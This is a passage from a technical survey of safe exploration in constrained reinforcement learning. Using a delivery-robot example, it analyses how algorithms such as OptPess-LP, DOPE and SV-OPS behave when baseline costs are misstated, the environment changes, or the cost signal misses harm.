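DOPE plays the baseline for a fixed number of episodes and then solves a linear program. Any solution is safe with high probability, even if the baseline is unsafe, because the pessimistic cost estimates come from data and do not depend on c′. In this example, however, the program has no solution, because the robot has data only on the lobby, whose pessimistic cost is at least 0.5, and the allowances for the corridor are still at their widest. Playing the baseline whenever the program has no solution is sensible if the baseline is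 safe, but here it would continue the violations. DOPE can recover only if the unsafe baseline also provides data on a safer policy, as it would if it alternated between the two routes.

OptPess-LP cannot recover even then. It leaves the baseline only when the pessimistic estimate C⁺(π⁰) falls below the midpoint between c′ and τ. As long as the confidence bounds hold, C⁺(π⁰) is at least c₀, so if c₀ is above τ, the estimate never falls below the midpoint and the learner plays the baseline in every episode. Over a million rounds, this leads to 300,000 excess collisions. The data would be enough to prove the baseline unsafe long before that, but Liu and colleagues' algorithm has no test for it.

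### Overstated and understated slack

If the baseline is safe but its stated cost is wrong, OptPess-LP and DOPE respond in opposite ways. The table uses the robot's corridor baseline, which has a true cost of 0.1 and a slack of 0.1. It shows how long each warm-up lasts relative to its length when the stated cost is correct, and the factor 1 + 4H/ξ by which OptPess-LP enlarges its reward bonus.

| Stated cost | Stated slack | OptPess-LP's warm-up | DOPE's warm-up | OptPess-LP's bonus factor |
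| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | never ends | 0.25 | 201 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.44 | 268 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 401 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 4 | 801 |

If the stated cost is 0, the midpoint is 0.1. The estimate cannot fall below 0.1 because it is never below the true cost, which is also 0.1. In general, OptPess-LP never leaves a baseline whose true slack is at most half the stated slack, so it stays safe but has linear regret. If the stated cost is 0.05, the overestimate has to shrink to 0.025 instead of 0.05, which takes four times as much data.

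Overstating the slack also makes the reward bonus in OptPess-LP smaller, but not so small that it keeps the learner from ever trying the best policy. The regret proof's argument about the bonus requires the baseline's pessimistic cost to be below the midpoint, and the switching test checks this before every episode. Once the baseline passes, the bonus is large enough even if c′ is wrong. Only the bound on the warm-up fails, because its proof requires c₀ ≤ c′.

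DOPE has no such test. With a stated slack of 0.2, its warm-up ends after a quarter of the necessary time, and the program may then have no solution. Any solution is safe, but the bonus may be too small. In the earlier one-step problem with a threshold of 0.4, a familiar action earns 0.9, and the best action earns 1 but has a cost allowance of 0.05. Suppose the baseline's cost is 0.3 but is stated as 0.1. The learner can then play the best action with probability 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. A bonus just large enough for the stated slack is 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17. This gives the mixture an optimistic value of 0.78, which is below 0.9, so the learner always chooses the familiar action.

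DOPE's published bonus is three times as large, which is enough to raise the value to 1 in this example, but DOPE's regret proof no longer guarantees this. DOPE+ has the same fixed warm-up, and its bonus depends on the stated slack. Yu and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the baseline's exact cost.

Understating the slack reduces reward but does not cause constraint violations. It makes OptPess-LP's switching test easier to pass, but a stated baseline cost of 0.15 doubles both the bonus and the part of the regret bound that grows with √K. DOPE instead runs the baseline for four times as long.

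Learners that flip a coin between policies are more exposed to an overstated slack, because c′ enters the safety calculation itself. Zuo and Stradi choose γ so that γw + (1 − γ)c′ = τ, where w is the highest plausible cost of the candidate. If the baseline's true cost is c₀, the mixture may cost as much as

τ + (1 − γ)(c₀ − c′).

If τ = 0.4, w = 1, and the baseline's stated cost is 0.2 but its true cost is 0.3, then γ is 0.25 and the mixture's cost may be as high as 0.475. The learner can therefore exceed the limit of 0.4 even though its baseline is safe.

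An overstated slack can also end MA-OPS's search for a better baseline too early, since the search stops if the stated slack is at least half of ρ⁺, the optimistic estimate of the largest slack available. But a stated slack above ρ⁺ can be recognized as false, because with high probability no policy has that much slack.

### When the environment has changed

If the corridor became crowded after certification but before learning began, the baseline may be unsafe. A change during learning also distorts the estimates, because the algorithms average over all earlier episodes. Suppose the corridor averages 0.1 collisions per round for 10,000 rounds and 0.25 from then on. The overall average reaches the limit of 0.2 only after another 20,000 rounds, during which there are 1,000 more collisions than the limit allows. The pessimistic estimate would exceed the limit sooner because it includes error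 allowances, but the learner would then return to the baseline, which is the corridor.

If only the lobby gets busier, the corridor remains a safe fallback, and the difficulty is noticing the change in time. If abrupt changes are possible, no learner can guarantee safety in every episode, because the first affected episode happens before the learner has any data about the change. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) describes keeping violations small or at zero as difficult or impossible without knowing how the environment will change. Its algorithm restarts periodically and requires the designer to know an upper bound on the total change over the run.

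Restarting adds many rounds for a learner with a long warm-up. OptPess-LP would have to repeat billions of baseline rounds at each restart, and those rounds are safe only if the change has not affected the baseline.

Other results limit constraint violations instead of preventing them. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) proves that regret and the sum of positive violations both grow at most like √T + C over T episodes, where C measures how much the reward and cost distributions change. A brief change adds little to C. A permanent shift halfway through the run makes C proportional to T, and the bound then allows violations in a constant share of all episodes.

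*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) reports zero violation, with regret of order K^(3/4) in linear CMDPs. Its algorithms are meant to work without a known limit on the total change. Zero violation here cannot mean that every episode is safe under arbitrary abrupt changes, because the first episode affected by a change may violate the constraints.

Retraining for the new conditions needs its own safety argument. *SafeAdapt* (2026) adapts a policy to new dynamics while provably keeping it safe on the original task, but this guarantee does not cover the new task. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that existing methods generally lack an explicit criterion for when the environment is changing too fast for the learner to adapt safely.

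### A cost that misses the harm

Suppose the robot's bumper sensor misses half of all collisions. The corridor then has a measured cost of 0.05 and the lobby 0.25, so the threshold of 0.2 appears to allow the lobby in 75% of rounds. The true cost of that policy is 0.4, twice the limit. Every proof still holds for the measured cost, and more data only makes the learner more certain of it. The reward doesn't reveal the violation either, since it rises from 5 points under the best policy that truly meets the limit to 7 under this one.

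Here the baseline is still safe, with a true cost of 0.1, and the harm comes from departing from it. A learner that maximises reward is also likely to find the places where the sensor works worst, if the forbidden behaviour yields high reward there.

If an audit shows that the sensor misses at most half of the collisions in every state, the manager can restore the guarantee by lowering the measured threshold to 0.1. This reduces the measured slack from 0.15 to 0.05. Adjusting the threshold does not help if the sensor misses a type of harm completely.

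People can sometimes recognise harm that nobody has managed to write down as a cost function. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) tests this situation with an oracle that only labels whole episodes as over the limit or not, and reports safe final policies with competitive rewards. However, training began from a policy learned without any constraint, so the experiment does not show how to stay safe during learning. The method also depends on the oracle recognising the harm.

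### Errors in a return floor

A floor on return depends on the baseline's return R₀ in the same way. Suppose R₀ is 0.6 and α is 0.1, so the intended floor is 0.54 per episode. If the designer enters 0.5 for R₀ instead, the floor drops to 0.45, and the learner may fall 25% behind the baseline instead of 10%. Under the cumulative condition of Garcelon and colleagues, the total return after 10,000 exploratory episodes could be 900 below the intended floor and still pass the learner's test.

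Overestimating the baseline's return R₀ is safe but slows learning. If the true return is 0.6 and the per-episode floor is 90% of the stated return, stating 0.65 raises the floor from 0.54 to 0.585 and cuts the slack ξ from 0.06 to 0.015. Measuring the baseline then takes 16 times as long, because the time is proportional to 1/ξ². If the stated return is above about 0.667, the baseline itself falls short of the floor, and a learner such as EpsMix repeats the baseline unless its data happen to show that another policy meets the floor.

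Under the cumulative condition, an overestimate has two opposing effects, because it raises the floor but also gives the learner too much credit for past baseline episodes. *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (2021) proves that using an upper confidence bound in both places is still safe. With α = 0.1, there are two cases:

- If the baseline accounts for at least 90% of rounds, those rounds alone earn 90% of the baseline's total.
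- Otherwise, the higher floor outweighs the extra credit.

A learner can deliberately overestimate R₀ at first and reduce the error as data arrive. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* proves that not knowing the baseline's reward does not change the growth rate of regret. When the floor applies to every round, *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) gives the penalty as a constant factor of (2 − α)², or about 3.6 when α is 0.1. If R₀ comes from historical data instead, as *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) suggests, those data have to describe current conditions, since data from a poor year would set the floor too low.

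### Checking the baseline while using it

For a cost limit, the corresponding precaution is to give the algorithm an upper confidence bound on the baseline's cost, which yields a lower bound on the baseline's slack. OptPess-LP then provably stays safe, but it uses a larger reward bonus.

Liu and colleagues' procedure for measuring an unknown baseline cost ends only when the data show enough slack. An unsafe baseline has no slack, so as long as the estimates are valid, the learner would keep running it until the last episode. The printed error allowance after k runs, √(log(2K/δ)/(kH)), also appears too small for long episodes, because it shrinks as the episode length H grows, although an episode's cost can vary by up to H. Hoeffding's inequality gives H√(log(2K/δ)/(2k)), which is about 22 times as wide when H = 10, so reaching the same accuracy would take 500 times as many episodes.

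The procedure needs a second stopping rule for a baseline that turns out to be unsafe. The betting test that Tangri and Calliess use for certification can provide one if it bets that the cost is above the limit, so that collisions increase the capital. The test raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100. If the baseline is within the limit, the probability of an alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

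With the best stake and independent collisions, the lobby baseline would set off the alarm after about 30 rounds on average, with about 9 excess collisions instead of 750. A baseline that averages 0.25 collisions per round would take about 780 rounds to detect, because it is much harder to distinguish from one that averages 0.2.

This test is slow to detect a later change because the bettor loses capital while the baseline is safe. After 1,000 ordinary corridor rounds with the stake chosen for the lobby, reaching the alarm level would take about 1,500 rounds at the lobby's collision rate. Restarting the test every 100 rounds avoids this delay, but each restart adds a chance of a false alarm, up to a total of 10% over 1,000 rounds. Raising the alarm level to 1,000 brings that total back to 1%, but detection then takes about 45 rounds instead of 30 if the change coincides with a restart.

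### Correcting or replacing the baseline

An alarm is useful only if the learner has something safer to do. One option is to learn from the faulty baseline without relying on it for safety. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020) present an algorithm that alternates between raising the expected return, moving closer to the baseline, and projecting the policy onto the set that satisfies the constraints. They prove that it converges in finite time. Across five control tasks, it had a tenth as many violations as competing methods and 40% more reward on average, but violations still occurred.

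*Safety Correction from Baseline* (2022) trains a second policy to correct the baseline policy. In a simulated locomotion task, the baseline broke the limit at almost every step, with an average cost close to 500 in 500-step episodes. The corrected policy became safe within a million interactions. But both policies started from scratch, and the method does not guarantee an optimal result.

Gradient methods can also reduce an unsafe policy's constraint violation step by step. In the experiments of *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), RL-SGF and the standard method CPO recovered from an unsafe start much faster than a primal-dual method. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) includes a theorem for policies that appear to violate the constraint, which holds under conditions on the step size and the amount of data. In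 both cases, episodes run before the policy recovers can still be unsafe.

Sometimes the designer has records of the baseline but not the policy itself, for example because human operators made the decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates the baseline from those records and applies SPIBB. The paper proves guarantees relative to the true baseline, and its experiments show little loss compared with knowing that baseline. The guarantees concern return, so they do not make an unsafe baseline safe.

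Keeping several baselines is another option. *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* (2022) trains policies that behave differently when started in the same conditions, so that a higher-level controller can switch between them. Choosing among baselines at random also limits the effect of one wrong baseline before anyone detects the error. If the robot has four baselines with a stated cost of 0.1 and one of them really costs 0.5, picking one at random before each round gives an expected cost of (3 × 0.1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.2, exactly the limit. This protection requires the stated costs of the other three to be correct, so it fails if one cause, such as a crowded building in December, raises the cost of all four.

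## Learning when no safe policy is known

If the designer has no baseline, no learner can guarantee a safe first episode, as the two-world example showed. But as long as some strictly feasible policy exists, a learner can keep the total violation below a constant, however many episodes it runs. The available algorithms differ in whether safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in the total, and in whether the violations eventually stop.

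### Putting a price on cost

OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, needs to know the cost c₀ of some strictly feasible policy, but not the policy itself. It replaces the hard limit with a price. Before episode k, the learner chooses the policy that maximises

R̃(π) − (λ/η) · C̃(π),

where R̃ and C̃ are estimates of reward and cost, λ is a multiplier that starts at zero, and η = ξH√k is a scaling factor. The ratio λ/η is the price, in points of reward per unit of cost. The learner then updates the multiplier:

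λ ← max(0, λ + C̃(πₖ) + εₖ − τ).

The Lagrange multiplier therefore responds to a tightened threshold, τ − εₖ, where εₖ shrinks roughly like 1/√k. This tightening is the only source of caution, because the learner lowers its cost estimates by the error allowance, whereas OptPess-LP raises them.

Suppose the delivery robot already has exact estimates and εₖ is 0.02. A lobby round earns four points more than a corridor round and causes 0.4 more collisions, so the robot takes the lobby whenever the multiplier λ is below 10 points per collision. Each lobby round raises λ by 0.32 and each corridor round lowers it by 0.08, so λ stays level only if the robot makes four corridor rounds for every lobby round. Those five rounds cause 0.9 expected collisions, which is 0.1 below the limit of 1.0, and this margin helps offset earlier violations.

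### Why the total stops growing

The proof splits the total violation into two sums:

Σ (C(πₖ) − τ) = Σ (C(πₖ) − C̃(πₖ)) + Σ (C̃(πₖ) − τ).

The first sum is how far the lowered estimates fall below the true costs. Its main part is at most 8W, where W = H²√(S³AK · log(K/δ′)) and δ′ = δ/(16S²AH).

The update rule controls the second sum. In every episode λ rises by at least C̃(πₖ) + εₖ − τ, so the second sum is at most the final value of λ minus the sum of all the εₖ. Liu and colleagues show that the growing part of λ is at most 8H²√K, and they chose εₖ so that its sum is about 10W. The total violation is therefore at most about

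8W + 8H²√K − 10W + a constant.

For the robot, W is hundreds of times larger than H²√K, so the growing part of this expression is negative, which means the deliberate caution adds up faster than the errors it has to cover.

The constant comes from the first C″ episodes, before εₖ has fallen to half the slack. Until then, there may be no policy that meets the tightened threshold. C″ is of order H⁴S³A/ξ², up to a logarithmic factor. With high probability, the violation is at most of order

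C″ · (H − τ) + H²√(S³A · C″),

which does not depend on K. For a slack of at most 1, the regret bound is the same as for OptPess-LP, with a leading term of (H³/ξ) · √(S³AK). The algorithm needs less computation than OptPess-LP, since it finds each policy by working backwards through the episode instead of solving a linear program.

As with the other algorithms, the published constants are very large. For the robot, with δ = 0.05, C″ is about 78 trillion rounds. The first εₖ is about 259,000, although no round can have more than ten collisions. After 1,000 rounds the penalty is over 500,000 points per collision, so the robot ignores reward almost completely. It still doesn't settle in the corridor, because the lowered collision estimates make whichever route it has tried less often look safer. It would split its rounds roughly evenly between the two routes and cause about 300 collisions, 100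 more than the limit allows.

### Later safe episodes cancel earlier unsafe ones

The total in this bound is signed, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. Liu and colleagues describe the algorithm as violating the constraint during its initial episodes, but in some environments the violations never stop. The learner picks the best action in every state, so each of its policies is deterministic. The robot can therefore match the reward of the best permitted policy only by alternating between the routes. In the long run, about a quarter of its rounds have an expected cost of 0.5. Over a million rounds, the excess over the cost limit in these rounds adds up to 75,000 expected collisions, while the signed total stays below the bound's constant.

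The tightened threshold came from work on single-step problems. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) proves that the total violation is zero from some round onwards, and that this round does not depend on the run's length. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) reports "zero constraint violation" for a learner that does not estimate transition probabilities. This result holds only above a minimum run length, so it must refer to the total after offsetting. For the robot, the minimum is about 10³⁰ rounds, even without the logarithmic factors.

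A shrinking safety margin can also work when violations cannot be offset. Zuo and colleagues use one to obtain their near-constant bound on the sum of positive violations without a known safe policy.

### Three levels of prior knowledge

Stradi and colleagues count only positive violations, because avoiding a collision today does not undo an earlier crash. They let an adversary choose the rewards in every episode, while costs come from one fixed distribution. Regret is then the difference between the most that any single permitted policy would have earned over the whole run and what the learner earned.

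Their first algorithm, SV-OPS, assumes only that some policy meets the limit, possibly with no slack. The learner keeps an occupancy measure and updates it after each episode:

1. It estimates the loss, meaning the missed reward, of every state–action pair it visited. It divides each observed loss by an upper bound on the probability of visiting that pair, plus a small constant, so that rarely visited pairs count for more.
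2. It reduces the weight of pairs with high estimated losses.
3. It moves to the nearest occupancy measure whose cost, according to lowered estimates, is within the limit.

As long as the confidence bounds hold, every policy that truly meets the limit passes the test in step 3. The learner therefore never rules out the best permitted policy, which keeps its regret low. As the estimates improve, fewer unsafe policies pass, so violations become smaller.

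The second algorithm, S-OPS, is the coin-flipping learner from earlier sections, and SV-OPS supplies its candidate policy. The third, CV-OPS, must first find a strictly feasible policy.

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. X again counts each position at each step as a separate state, ρ is the Slater margin, and B is a constant that depends on the algorithms CV-OPS uses for its search.

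| What the learner knows | Algorithm | Regret | Sum of positive violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some policy meets the limit | SV-OPS | HX√(AK) | HX√(AK) |
| A strictly feasible policy and its cost | S-OPS | H³X√(AK) / min(ξ, ξ²) | 0 |
| Some policy is strictly feasible | CV-OPS | H³X√(AK) / min(ρ, ρ²) + HB⁴/ρ⁴ | HB⁴/ρ⁴ |

With the later improvement by Zuo and Stradi, the growing part of the regret bound for S-OPS is H²X√(AK)/ξ.

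SV-OPS has the lowest regret bound because it is allowed to keep violating the limit. For the robot, its bound on total violation over K rounds is about 2,800√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. A robot that always took the lobby would exceed the limit by only 0.3 per round, so the bound is higher than that robot's total violation until about 90 million rounds.

CV-OPS can have a lower regret bound than S-OPS over a long run, even though it starts with less knowledge. The growing term in its bound depends on the largest slack in the environment, while the one for S-OPS depends on the slack of its given baseline. A designer with a poor baseline might therefore have a reason to ignore it and accept some violations, but MA-OPS removes that reason.

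Two later papers improve on the first row. SV-OPS solves an optimisation problem over whole occupancy measures in every episode. For rewards drawn from a fixed distribution, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) obtains the same √K growth for regret and positive violations with policy updates that need less computation.

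*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) lets the costs change arbitrarily as well. The learner uses plain averages of past costs, but gives more weight to recent observations if its violations grow larger than random variation would explain. If the costs come from a fixed distribution, regret and positive violations both grow like √K, and this guarantee does not require a strictly feasible policy. If the costs change arbitrarily, the signed total of violations still grows more slowly than K, but the learner is guaranteed to approach only a fraction m/(1 + m) of the best unconstrained reward, where m is the margin that the safest policy keeps at every step and in every episode. For example, if m = 0.25, the fraction is one fifth.

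### Finding a safe policy first, then learning from it

CV-OPS ignores reward during its first stage. One algorithm chooses policies to reduce cost, and a second puts more weight on whichever limit the policies violate most. With a single limit, there are no weights to adjust, so the search reduces to learning to minimise cost.

The search ends after t episodes if the observed costs are below the limit by a total of at least

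2P√(t · ln t) + 2D√t + 8H√(2t · ln(1/δ)),

where P and D are the constants in the regret bounds of the two search algorithms. As the learner gets better at reducing cost, the total on the left grows like ρt. It eventually overtakes the square roots, so the search ends after a number of episodes that does not depend on K.

The learner then builds a baseline by drawing at random from all the policies it played during the search. The baseline's expected cost is the average of theirs, so the learner can estimate it from the observed costs. Subtracting an error allowance from the average observed slack gives a lower bound on the baseline's slack. With high probability, this bound is valid and at least ρ/2. From then on the learner runs S-OPS with the new baseline, and every later episode is safe.

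The baseline still contains the policies from the start of the search. If the robot took the lobby in 5% of its search rounds, the baseline also takes it in 5% of rounds, so its expected cost is 0.12 instead of the corridor's 0.1.

The search takes a long time. Suppose the robot took the corridor in every search round and P and D were both zero. The total slack would be 0.1t, and with δ = 0.05 the last term of the test is about 196√t, so the search would still last 3.8 million rounds. With a more realistic P of HX√A, the published bound on the length of the search is about 6 × 10¹⁹ rounds. Stradi and colleagues note that a search algorithm without a logarithm in its regret bound would reduce the fourth powers in the table to squares, which would lower the bound to about 8 billion rounds.

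The violation bound counts each search round as if it had the highest possible cost. This is very pessimistic, because the test can succeed only if the average observed cost is below the limit. The bound is still a weak guarantee, because even with squares instead of fourth powers, the constant bound for CV-OPS is higher than the growing bound for SV-OPS over the first 700 trillion rounds.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates a search with limited violations from a later stage without any. The length of its search grows like one over the square of the margin, up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on that rate in general. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) proves that, for A separate actions and a margin of Γ, a reliable test may need at least

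(1 − 2δ)³ · A / (79Γ²)

tries on average to confirm that a safe action exists. With ten actions, a margin of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 923 tries.

### When a bounded total is enough

Suppose a learner guarantees that its positive violations never add up to more than 2. If the cost counts minor bumps and the limit is 0.2 per round, the robot is already allowed 2,000 bumps in 10,000 rounds. Two more raise the total by 0.1%, and that percentage shrinks as the run gets longer. Most building managers would accept this to avoid having to find a baseline.

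Now suppose a fall down the stairwell wrecks the robot and has a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.0001 per round. A round in which the robot is certain to fall exceeds the limit by 0.9999, so the same guarantee allows a fall in both of the first two rounds. A company with only one robot would lose it in the first fall, and the guarantee that later rounds are safe would be worthless to it.

Letting safe rounds offset unsafe ones weakens the guarantee further. A round with no risk is 0.0001 below the limit, so about 10,000 such rounds cancel one fall in the signed total, which then allows another.

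A company with 500 robots might be able to tolerate losing two, but only if it starts the robots one at a time, because the proofs assume that the learner updates its policy after every episode. If all 500 started together with the same untested policy, they could all take the ramp before the learner received data from the first fall.

For the company with a single robot, even a baseline that earns no reward is more useful than a bounded total. If parking in the depot has no risk, the robot has a slack of 0.0001, and the mixing rule lets it try the ramp in one round out of 10,000. That is very slow, but the limit allows no faster exploration when a fall is possible and the robot has no other information about the ramp.
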